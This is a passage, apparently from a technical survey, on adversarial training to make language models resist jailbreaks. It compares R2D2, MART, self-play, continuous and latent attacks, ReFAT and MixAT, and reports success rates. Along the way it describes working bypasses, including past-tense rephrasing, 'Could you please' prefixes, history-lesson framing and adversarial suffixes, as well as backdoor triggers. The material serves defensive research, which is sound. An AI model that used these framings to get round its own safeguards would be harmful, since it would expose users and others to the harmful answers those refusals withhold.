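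Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 rounds on Mistral 7B, which took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. The rounds used 4,000 improved attacks. Building those attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would alone have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours.

The trained model's ASR under GCG was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, both among the most robust open models of early 2024. The trained model also resisted every attack tested better than Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without R2D2. But the gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, a similar method to PAIR that explores several rewrites at once. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need several different kinds of attack. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while Mistral's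 own chat version scored 6.5.

### Language models that write attacks

Multi-round automatic red-teaming (MART) replaces the suffix search with an attacker model that writes ordinary sentences. Ge and colleagues at Meta started both the attacker and the target from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They gave the attacker about 1,700 human-written prompts and trained it to turn one malicious prompt into another of the same type.

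In each round, the attacker model writes variations on the prompts that drew unsafe answers in the previous round, and the target model answers them. Two reward models score every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. If an answer is unsafe, the prompt is added to the attacker's training data. If it is both safe and helpful, the prompt and answer are added to the target's training data. The helpfulness threshold excludes bare refusals, so the target learns mostly from its own more useful safe replies.

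Over four rounds, the share of unsafe answers to held-out human attacks fell from 31% to 15%, 10%, 6% and then 5%, as measured by the same kind of reward model that selected the training data. Human raters saw a smaller improvement, from 17% to 8%. The attacker's new prompts drew unsafe answers 30%, 32%, 20% and 10% of the time, becoming less effective after the second round. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because failures had become too rare to supply another round of training.

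The selection rule probably slowed progress. In the middle rounds, the target generated one answer per prompt, and unsafe answers went only to the attacker. The target therefore trained on prompts it had just handled well, where it had least to learn, and its failures affected its training only through the variations the attacker generated next. In the last round, Ge and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, which gave the target more chances to produce a safe one.

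A developer can also begin with a single attack seen in use. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that someone will eventually get past any defence, and that the developer will notice afterwards. They show the successful jailbreak to a language model, ask it to summarise the strategy, and have it write similar attacks for other harmful requests. They tried this 1,000 times for each of six strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and long fake dialogues.

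With one observed example of each strategy, Peng and colleagues' best defence cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. It barely increased refusals of ordinary requests. Generating more variations of the examples helped a lot, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. The defence was a fine-tuned classifier that screens the input, so the experiment is good evidence for generating variations of observed attacks but doesn't show that a chat model would learn as much from them. Peng and colleagues also chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep altering an attack until it worked again.

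### Training the attacker and the defender together

MART alternates between training its attacker and its defender. More recent methods update both continually by reinforcement learning, so the attacker always faces the current defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses one model as both attacker and defender.

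Each game starts with a plain request from WildJailbreak, harmful half of the time and harmless the other half. Under one set of instructions, the model reasons privately and rewrites the request as an attack, or as something that looks like one. Under another set, the same model sees only the rewritten prompt, reasons privately again and replies. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender's score is

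score = ±a (plus if the reply is harmless) ± b (plus if it refused a harmful prompt or answered a harmless one)

The attacker gets the negative of this score, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker also gets a bonus if its prompt stays harmful or harmless, like the original. Without that bonus, it could win points by sending a completely different prompt. Including harmless requests keeps the defender from winning by refusing everything.

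Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about its Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the reward model gives unsafe replies a negative score and any refusal zero, then no prompt draws an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium it must score at least zero on average. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could do better by sending that prompt every time and pushing the defender's score below zero, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

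The theorem covers every possible prompt, which is more than any test can do. It requires an attacker that can find any prompt, however, and the real one is a language model that a KL penalty holds close to ordinary text. The extra bonuses also change the game. The results on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct are those of a model still some way from equilibrium:

| | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
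|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | 74% | 51% | 37% |
| ASR, WildGuardTest attacks | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| ASR, HarmBench attacks | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| ASR, DAN attacks | 22% | 10% | 11% |
| Harmless attack-style prompts answered | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Both trained models also learned from the original model's answers to ordinary prompts, which kept their conversation from deteriorating. Self-play did better than fixed attacks on three of the four collections. PAIR, run directly against the models, succeeded on 22% of requests before self-play and 11% after it. A different classifier scored the PAIR attacks, so the improvement isn't just a matter of scoring well on WildGuard. Generating the attacks during training took 44% to 48% more time than using fixed ones, not counting the time spent on ordinary prompts. Including ordinary prompts, a full run on an eight-billion-parameter Llama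 model took about three and a half hours.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the zero-sum score and the use of one model as attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe, and that a model learning to refuse may also refuse to attack. A zero-sum score can also reward the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish. Under Self-RedTeam's rules, gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt counts as harmless but not as a refusal, so the attacker loses less than it would if the defender refused. A safe partial answer gets the same score as gibberish, so the rules discourage such answers even though they are more helpful than refusals.

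AdvGame trains two models, an attacker and a defender. If the original request was harmful, the attacker wins by getting an answer, and the defender wins by steering the user to safe, related information. If the request was harmless, the attacker wins when the defender avoids the question. Neither model wins with gibberish. A language model judge compares two replies at a time and picks the better one, because language models compare replies more reliably than they score them.

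On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PAIR succeeded on 45% of requests against the original model, 37% against Self-RedTeam and 7% against AdvGame. GCG succeeded on 62%, 23% and 25%, so AdvGame had no advantage over Self-RedTeam against gibberish suffixes, which AdvGame's attacker never writes. (Liu and colleagues had measured 31% and 19% for PAIR on the first two models, which shows how much ASR depends on the test.) Training took a lot of compute, up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. Results were worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which afterwards answered only 70% of harmless attack-style prompts, down from 99%, although its score on XSTest's safe questions rose.

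Most of AdvGame's gain didn't depend on the attacker's learning. Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen run with an attacker that learned the required format but never improved. The ASR on WildJailbreak attacks fell from 70% for the original model to 17% with the fixed attacker and 9% with the learning one. Two other changes reduced the gain more. Replacing the pairwise judge with one that scores replies singly left the ASR at 31%, and sampling prompts and replies from the latest version of each model, instead of a running average of recent versions, left it at 50%.

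### Keeping the attacks varied

Training an attacker model only to succeed doesn't reward it for varying its attacks, so it can end up relying on one. Suppose an attacker starts out using two tricks equally often, one of which works 90% of the time and the other 60%. If success earns a reward of 1 and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of using the better trick by exp(0.3 / 0.1), or about 20. The attacker then uses that trick 95% of the time, even though the other would still work 60% of the time.

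When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its attacks became repetitive. By the end, 86% of them used the same tactic from a list of 35, and the attacker tended to write about a disinformation campaign whatever request it started from. It also preserved the request's original intent only about 60% of the time, so part of its success came from changing the request.

The usual ASR doesn't reveal this kind of collapse because it counts only whether an attack succeeds once. *WildTeaming at Scale* proposes a stricter measure, which gives each method 30 tries per request and averages its success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five clearly different attacks that work. A method that always finds one but never a second scores 20%. Against the open model Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming, PAIR and AutoDAN (which evolves new jailbreaks from hand-written ones) all had ordinary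 ASRs between 89% and 94%, but they scored 88%, 60% and 19% respectively on the stricter measure.

WildTeaming varies its attacks by drawing tactics at random, with no reward that could favour one of them. R2D2 replaces 20% of its pool with fresh attacks every 50 rounds. Hu and colleagues sample prompts from a diffusion model, which generates text by a different process from ordinary language models. In self-play, a trick stops earning reward once the defender learns to resist it, which pushes the attacker to find others. In Liu and colleagues' self-play experiment, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against a fixed defender. That is still few compared with the thousands of tactics in the chatbot logs. Private reasoning before each attack also seems to increase variety, since self-play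 without it produced the least varied attacks of all.

A set of attacks can also contain many tactics and still consist entirely of single English messages. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, note that human attackers rarely cover other languages and that automated methods mostly stick to English or to one turn. Their automated attacker, which holds conversations in several languages, found up to 195% more vulnerabilities in non-English conversations than the standard approach of single English prompts. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it halved the success rate of PAIR but reduced that of X-Teaming, an attack that plans across several turns, only from 76% to 66%.

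## Attacks on embeddings and activations during training

R2D2, MART and self-play all train a model on attacks written as text, and finding those attacks can take far more compute than the training itself. Other methods use less compute by altering the embeddings or activations that the model computes from a harmful request. They alter these until a harmful reply becomes likely, then train the model to refuse anyway. The main doubt is whether a model that resists these alterations also resists jailbreaks that a person could type.

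### Why searching over words is slow

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an *embedding*, a list of numbers (often a few thousand). The rest of the model does arithmetic on those numbers, and the gradient shows which small change to an embedding would make a harmful reply more likely. But the table has only one embedding per token, so the changed embedding almost never matches a real token, and someone who can only send text can't use it.

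An attacker who can only change text has to search through possible token sequences, and a 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ of them. GCG uses gradients to narrow the search but must still run the model on every candidate it tries. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) and five backward passes (gradient calculations) for each attack that R2D2 prepares.

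The search becomes much easier if the attack need not be text. The attacker then adds a vector δ to each embedding, and the only rule is that δ may be no longer than a small limit ε. Suppose a model reduces a request to two numbers h and computes a refusal score w · h, with w = (3, 4). For some harmful request the score is 2, so the model refuses with probability σ(2) = 0.88. If the attacker may move h by 0.5, the worst move points directly against w:

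δ = −0.5 · (3, 4) / 5 = (−0.3, −0.4)

change in score = 3 · (−0.3) + 4 · (−0.4) = −2.5

The score falls to −0.5 and the refusal probability to 0.38. In a linear model, the largest possible drop is ε times the length of w, and one gradient computation is enough to find it.

The effect of a move depends heavily on its direction. A move of 0.5 along (0.8, −0.6) would leave the score at 2. If the model had 4,096 numbers instead of two, and w had the same length, a random move of 0.5 would typically change the score by only 2.5 / √4096, or about 0.04. This is one reason random noise was a poor substitute for real attacks in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on images.

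Real models are not linear, so the gradient changes as the embeddings move. *Projected gradient descent* therefore takes several small steps and shortens δ whenever it exceeds the limit.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues built this search into a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT). It takes ten steps per attack and limits δ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's token embeddings. Each harmful request x comes with a harmful reply y⁻, and the search looks for the δ that makes y⁻ most likely. Writing x + δ for the request with altered embeddings, and x′ and y′ for an ordinary prompt and its answer, the training loss is

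loss = −log π(ȳ | x + δ) + log π(y⁻ | x + δ) − log π(y′ | x′)

The three terms correspond to R2D2's toward, away and chat losses, with altered embeddings in place of a suffix. The refusal ȳ is always the same short apology. The ordinary prompts, which Xhonneux and colleagues call utility data, come from UltraChat, a public collection of chat conversations.

The away term has no lower limit, as in Hu and colleagues' loss, so Xhonneux and colleagues reduce its slope to a thousandth of its original value once the term passes a chosen threshold. They do the same for the toward term. They also tried the bounded term from R2D2, but found no settings that left the model both robust and useful.

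Their other method, CAPO, is based on preference training and needs no utility data. It compares the trained model under attack with the reference model π₀ on the plain request:

g = log(π(ȳ | x + δ) / π₀(ȳ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x + δ) / π₀(y⁻ | x))

loss = (g − 1 / (2β))²

DPO always rewards a larger gap g, but this loss is lowest at a target value of g and rises again beyond it. If β is 0.25, the target is g = 2, where the odds of the refusal over the harmful reply are about seven times what the reference model gives without an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that having a target keeps the model close enough to its starting point that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. A smaller β sets a higher target, which made the model more robust but less useful in their tests.

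CAT and CAPO require far less computation than R2D2. A full R2D2 run took about 166 million forward and backward passes, compared with 234,000 for CAT (roughly 700 times fewer) and 553,000 for CAPO (roughly 300 times fewer). On one A100 GPU, a single weight update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and about three seconds with CAT or CAPO.

On 40 HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on every request after CAPO, though with 40 requests a true success rate of 7% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a Gemma model with the CAPO loss but no attack, it gained no robustness, so the robustness came from altering the embeddings. Attacking the embeddings in one large step during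 training worked about as well as using ten small ones, whereas Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers had needed the multi-step search.

### Attacking the hidden layers

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) adds δ to the *activations* of the hidden layers, which circuit breakers also alter, instead of to the embeddings. Researchers hope that deeper layers represent meanings more than words, so that one small change can stand in for many prompts. Casper, Schulze and colleagues applied LAT to backdoors and unforeseen attacks in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Their attack is untargeted, meaning it makes the desired reply less likely without aiming for any particular bad one.

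Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the attack a target. For each request, they look for changes that make a harmful reply likely and a refusal unlikely, then train the model on the reverse. With π now computed under the altered activations, the two losses are

attack loss = −log π(y⁻ | x) − log(1 − π(ȳ | x))

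defence loss = −log π(ȳ | x) − log(1 − π(y⁻ | x))

The defence loss contains the bounded term that failed for Xhonneux and colleagues, so the defence's success probably depends on the rest of the set-up. In Llama-2-7B, the attack altered layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on δ at each layer. It changed activations only at the request's tokens, because the attack and the defence use different replies.

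Their full method for jailbreaks attacks the embeddings as well as the hidden layers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of prefills from 49% to 7%, GCG from 20% to 1% and PAIR from 9% to 3%. Training on the plain requests alone, with the same kinds of reply, gave rates of 14%, 4% and 14%. The 9% starting rate for PAIR depends heavily on the judge. HarmBench's grader put it at 54%, although the two judges led to similar conclusions about which defence was better. An untargeted version did about as well against most attacks but much worse against prefills and GCG.

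A different experiment gives stronger evidence for attacking hidden layers. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove a *backdoor*, a secret phrase that triggers harmful answers, from each of five models without knowing the phrase. Other researchers had planted the backdoors. When the phrase was present, a reward model scored one model's answers at −12.9. Ordinary DPO raised the score to −8.7, and DPO with latent attacks raised it to 2.7. A search over text would have had to find the phrase, or something close to it, by chance.

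The method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, and the GPU-hours figure is probably a better guide to what a developer would save. The method is also hard to tune. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the results depended on the data, the choice of layers and the limit on δ. They tested no model with more than ten billion parameters.

### Removing the refusal feature

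Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) does away with the search. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, calculate this direction at each layer from the last token of the user's message:

r = (average of h over harmful requests) − (average of h over harmless requests)

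To remove the feature from a request, they scale r to length 1, giving r̂, and subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), the part of h along r̂ has length 2. Removing it leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r̂. The model loses its clearest sign that the request is harmful but keeps the rest of what it computed about the request.

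Yu and colleagues present good evidence that real jailbreaks do something similar. They took successful attacks of four kinds, including GCG, PAIR and hand-written prompts, and measured how each kind shifted the activations. The average shifts pointed roughly opposite to r in all three models they tested. When they put the missing feature back, nearly all the attacks stopped working. The evidence is weaker for their further claim that removing the feature approximates the worst possible change. They compared r with 99 random directions and found that r was nearly always the most damaging in the last few layers, but random directions are a weak comparison, as the linear example shows.

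Yu and colleagues train the model to refuse harmful requests and remove the feature at every layer for a random share of them, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The feature moves as the weights change, so they recalculate it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They also train on helpful answers to harmless requests, and leave the feature in place when the finished model is in use. The table shows their results and the passes needed per training example. The last attack removes the feature from the finished model, which requires access to its weights.

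| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Feature removed | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27% | 30% | 53% | none |
| R2D2 | 23% | 19% | 44% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 12% | 16% | 37% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9% | 21% | 45% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13% | 12% | 10% | 1.5 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 64% | 70% | 86% | none |
| R2D2 | 23% | 40% | 45% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 20% | 46% | 67% | 11 / 11 |
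| ReFAT | 17% | 22% | 21% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT leads in the "feature removed" column, as expected, because it trains on that attack. The other methods' results in that column are more informative, because they show that the models still relied heavily on one direction. ReFAT also did best against PAIR, with a small fraction of the compute. Some of the GCG prompts that still succeeded against it had made the model switch to Italian or slang, and Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the feature from more varied language.

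In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) remove only part of the feature that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They compare the activations for pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and select the entries of the activation vector where the difference varies least from pair to pair. During training, they subtract the average difference from those entries alone, to disturb the representation of the rest of the request as little as possible.

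Their other addition, the calibration, works after training and addresses over-refusal. A small linear classifier estimates the probability P = σ(w · h + b) that a request is *pseudo-harmful*, meaning harmless but alarming in appearance. If P exceeds a threshold P₀, the method moves h towards the harmless side by the shortest distance that brings P down to P₀:

distance = (w · h + b − σ⁻¹(P₀)) / ‖w‖

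With w = (3, 4), b = 0, a score of 2 and a threshold of 0.05, the distance is (2 + 2.94) / 5, or about 0.99. The calculation is the same as in the linear attack, and here it is used to make the model more willing to answer. Yi and colleagues report a better balance between safety and usefulness than existing defences across five kinds of jailbreak. However, the formula moves any request that scores above the threshold, and the classifier has learned to tell pseudo-harmful requests from harmless ones, not from harmful ones, so the method could also make the model more willing to answer a truly harmful request.

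### Whether the protection carries over to real prompts

The changes made in training barely overlap with those an attacker makes, unlike in image classification, where both are of the same kind. If two token embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, they are 1.41 apart, but CAT moves each embedding by at most 0.1. The only real prompt within that distance is then the plain request. δ also cannot add words, whereas a role-play jailbreak may add hundreds. A model could resist every permitted δ and still fail on every jailbreak, so any protection against real prompts has to come from generalisation.

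Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove that such generalisation is possible in a much simpler model. Their linear transformer reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. In training, an attacker moves the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. In testing, the attacker instead changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ, much as a suffix changes the end of a prompt. The squared error in testing is at most of the order of

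(1 + Mρ² / N²) · Σ sᵢ⁴ / (s_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant

The values sᵢ measure how strongly the embedding table stretches its inputs in different directions, and s_min is the smallest of them. If s_min is 1 and the table stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 2 divides the first part by 17. Training on altered embeddings therefore lowers an upper bound on the error from altered inputs. The actual error may be well below that bound, and the regression problem has no equivalent of rewording a request. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* also cites a related result on text attacks, which found that training on suffixes of one length can protect against much longer ones.

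The experiments in the same paper are more encouraging. Fu and Wang trained six chat models with CAT, which took about 15 minutes for each of the larger ones, and ran six attacks on each model. The success rate fell for 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 71% to 21%, and that of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, fell from 46% to 15%. Some of the other drops are less meaningful, because a model that answers everything badly will also give fewer useful answers to harmful requests. Mistral's answers to ordinary prompts beat those of an older reference model 91% of the time before CAT, but only 16% after. Qwen's win rate fell only from 91% to 77%, so its results are better evidence.

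Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, and all of them were variants of Gemma.

The contrary evidence comes mostly from readable attacks. *MixAT* (2025) reports that CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 47.5% to 7.5%, but TAP's stayed at 47.5% and PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. PAIR also succeeded on 42.5% of requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr, compared with the 10% that Xhonneux and colleagues had measured. Yu and colleagues, however, found that CAT roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Llama-3-8B, so the results depend on the details of training and testing.

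Some of the models failed without any attack algorithm. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and the R2D2 model would refuse a harmful command but comply when the same request began with "Could you please". Nearly all the training requests were commands, and the models had partly learned to refuse the imperative form. Sheshadri and colleagues got past their Llama-3 model by presenting a request about a weapon as a question from a school history lesson. Together, these results suggest that protection carries over well to gibberish suffixes but much less reliably to rewording.

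### Widening the range of attacks

One remedy is to start the continuous attack from a jailbreak instead of the plain request. *MixAT* uses rewrites from PAP, a cheap method that rephrases a request according to a list of strategies, and adds the worst δ to the embeddings of the rewrite. Some training batches still use the plain request plus δ. The comparison on Zephyr-7B separates the contributions of the two kinds of attack:

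| Training attacks | ASR, PAP | ASR, PAIR | ASR, GCG | Safe XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 99% |
| Continuous only (CAT) | 25% | 55% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Rewrites only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 94% |
| Rewrites or continuous, in separate batches | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 47% |
| Continuous attacks on top of rewrites | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 74% |

Training on rewritten requests protects against readable attacks, and training on continuous changes to embeddings or activations protects against adversarial suffixes, so a developer needs both. Combining the two also stopped PAIR, an attack not used in training. The attack success rates differ by multiples of 2.5 points, so each was probably measured on 40 requests, and small differences between them mean little. The combined method can greatly increase over-refusal. With it, Llama-3-8B answered only 40% of XSTest's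 safe questions, down from 98%. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training takes about as long as with CAT or CAPO.

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) argues that the attacks used in training produce too narrow a range of harmful replies. Targeted LAT pushes the model towards one prepared harmful answer, and removing the refusal feature tends to make it comply in the most direct way. Real jailbreaks also draw out harmful answers in character, in code or in another language, and a model trained to stop only direct compliance may not stop those.

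Their method searches for 64 directions at once, without using a harmful reply as a target. It adds each direction to the activations at layer 10 and measures the resulting shift at layer 20, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. The search maximises the *nuclear norm* of the 64 shifts, which is the sum of the singular values of the matrix they form. This favours large shifts that point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction have a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two at right angles have a nuclear norm of 2. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the directions, and to answer harmless ones as it did before.

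To check that the directions produce different behaviour, Chen and colleagues sort the model's replies to each request into groups by meaning and calculate the *semantic entropy*:

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over the groups c

Here p(c) is the share of replies in group c. The entropy is zero if all the replies mean the same thing, and 1.39 if they fall equally into four groups. Varied gibberish would also raise the entropy, so in one run Chen and colleagues counted only harmful replies. Over nine steps of the search, the share of harmful replies rose from 17% to 67% and the entropy from 0.07 to 0.70. Two equally common groups would give an entropy of about 0.70, so the 64 directions produced far fewer than 64 kinds of harmful reply to a typical request.

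Even so, the extra variety seems to help. CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in a coding task, had an average StrongREJECT score of 23 out of 100 against the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Targeted LAT and ReFAT lowered it to 20 and 19, while the new method lowered it to 6. The gain against TAP was smaller, with scores of 18, 15 and 12 for the three methods. The new method also increased over-refusal less than the other two did, from 6% to 12% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench.

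Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of directions rather than their number, because training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all 512. But the experiment compared these two sets only with a single targeted direction and with no attack. It would have needed a set of 64 similar directions to separate the effect of variety from that of number. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that adding a fixed vector only reaches activations near the original ones, and that real jailbreaks may produce activations much further away.

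## Why models trained on some attacks fail on others

The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained refused harmful commands but complied when the same request began politely. A common explanation for failures like this has four steps:

1. Developers train on a finite sample of attacks.
2. Natural language offers many more ways to phrase the same harmful request.
3. The model may learn what the sample looks like instead of what makes the requests harmful.
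4. Phrasings that look different therefore succeed.

Nobody disputes that the sample is finite or that other phrasings exist. WildJailbreak contains 82,728 attacks, but there are about 31 billion ways to choose just three of the 5,688 tactics behind it. A small sample can still be enough if the model generalises from it, and sometimes it does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, review evidence that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, perhaps because models represent an idea in much the same way whatever the language. (The transfer is incomplete, since translation into languages with little training data got past GPT-4.)

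The argument therefore depends on what the model learns from its sample of attacks. There is good evidence that it can learn their style. The Llama 2 model trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful attacks refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in the same style. But a jailbreak works through the opposite error, where the model complies with a harmful request because the style is unfamiliar.

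### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a very simple change of style, the tense of a request. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past, with up to 20 tries per request, and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. They then repeated the test with the future tense.

| Model | ASR, plain request | ASR, past tense | ASR, future tense |
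|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The R2D2 model was trained on thousands of optimised suffixes, but rewording requests in the past tense still succeeded on nearly every request. GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. GCG suffixes optimised on another model succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording, scored by the same judge (Llama-3 70B), succeeded on 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently blocked the known attack between the two models, but the new attack was more effective on the newer model.

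The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. With Llama-3 70B as the judge instead of GPT-4, the measured success rate falls from 53% to 25% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 98% to 56% on R2D2. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. A single try succeeded on 57% of requests against GPT-4o. If every request had that chance on each of 20 independent tries, almost all would have succeeded. Some still failed, so the model probably refuses some requests in any tense.

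Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe the attack works because past-tense requests are rare in the data developers use to teach refusal. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and varied the amount of ordinary conversation mixed in. They tested the attack on the other 50 requests.

| Share of refusals in the training data | ASR, past tense | Harmless requests refused |
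|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model also refused harmful requests that were not in the training data, so a few hundred examples were enough to close this gap. This strongly supports the idea that coverage was the problem, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to recognise harmful intent. The harmless requests in the last column matched the harmful ones in topic. Harmless questions about history would have better tested whether the model had simply learned to refuse requests in the past tense.

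Another possible explanation is that the model classifies the request as harmful but treats a question about history as acceptable. OpenAI's o1 models reason before they answer, and the summaries of their reasoning sometimes included a note that a request might be harmful before the model answered it as history. This would also explain why the future tense worked less well on every model in the table. Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not settle on an explanation, since the training data may also contain more hypothetical requests than historical ones.

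The results by topic fit the original argument better. Rephrasing requests in the past tense worked almost every time for hacking and fraud, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Requests on these last three topics tend to contain words that signal harm in any tense, so a lower success rate would be expected if the models relied partly on vocabulary.

### How later models have fared

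In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 jailbreak variations of each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most variations, but were most vulnerable to rephrasing the question in the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted this variation better, but it often worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave no success rates for individual attacks and found that its automatic grader made many errors.

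Two of the published examples show why past-tense results are hard to grade. When asked how people had promoted racism in the past, both Claude models described segregation laws and propaganda, as a history textbook might. OpenAI's o4-mini was asked how restaurants had deceived health inspectors, and it gave detailed advice that a restaurant could still use. Both count as failures, but I think only the second matters much.

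*Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (Hajizadeh, 2026) measured lower success rates for a single past-tense try, 20% on GPT-4o and 22% on GPT-4o-mini, counting a success only when two judges agreed. A related framing, which also treats the harm as a past event, succeeded on 58% of requests against GPT-4o but on none of 50 against two small GPT-5 models. The GPT-5 models named the historical framing when they refused, which suggests that OpenAI had trained them on something like it. After a further change of form, about half of the requests succeeded against the GPT-5 models, though Hajizadeh acknowledges that the set-up of this test may inflate that figure.

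*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that past-tense rewording also still works on several image generators. Recent chat models seem to resist rewording much better. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive version of each request, with no further search, drew harmful answers in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The most effective attack also differed between models, so a developer can't assume that an attack that fails on one model will fail on related models.

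### Sampling the missing prompts

Adding past-tense examples fixes the past-tense gap, but a developer would have to know about each gap in advance. Hu and colleagues instead propose distributional adversarial training (DAT), which samples prompts from something close to the whole of natural language.

They start from a distinction in statistics. Let ℓ(x, y⁻) be the loss on a prompt x and a harmful reply y⁻, after an attacker has made the worst possible change δ to the prompt's embeddings. Then

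population risk = the average of ℓ(x, y⁻) over all prompts and harmful replies, weighted by how often they occur in natural language

empirical risk = the average of ℓ(x, y⁻) over the training set

Training lowers the empirical risk, which is meant to lower the population risk too. Suppose that 60% of harmful requests are commands and 40% are questions about the past, and that a model trained only on commands has a loss of 0.1 on commands and 2.3 on questions. Its empirical risk is 0.1, but its population risk is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 0.98. A better search for δ around each command would do little to lower the loss on questions. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods concentrated on this search and neglected the choice of prompts.

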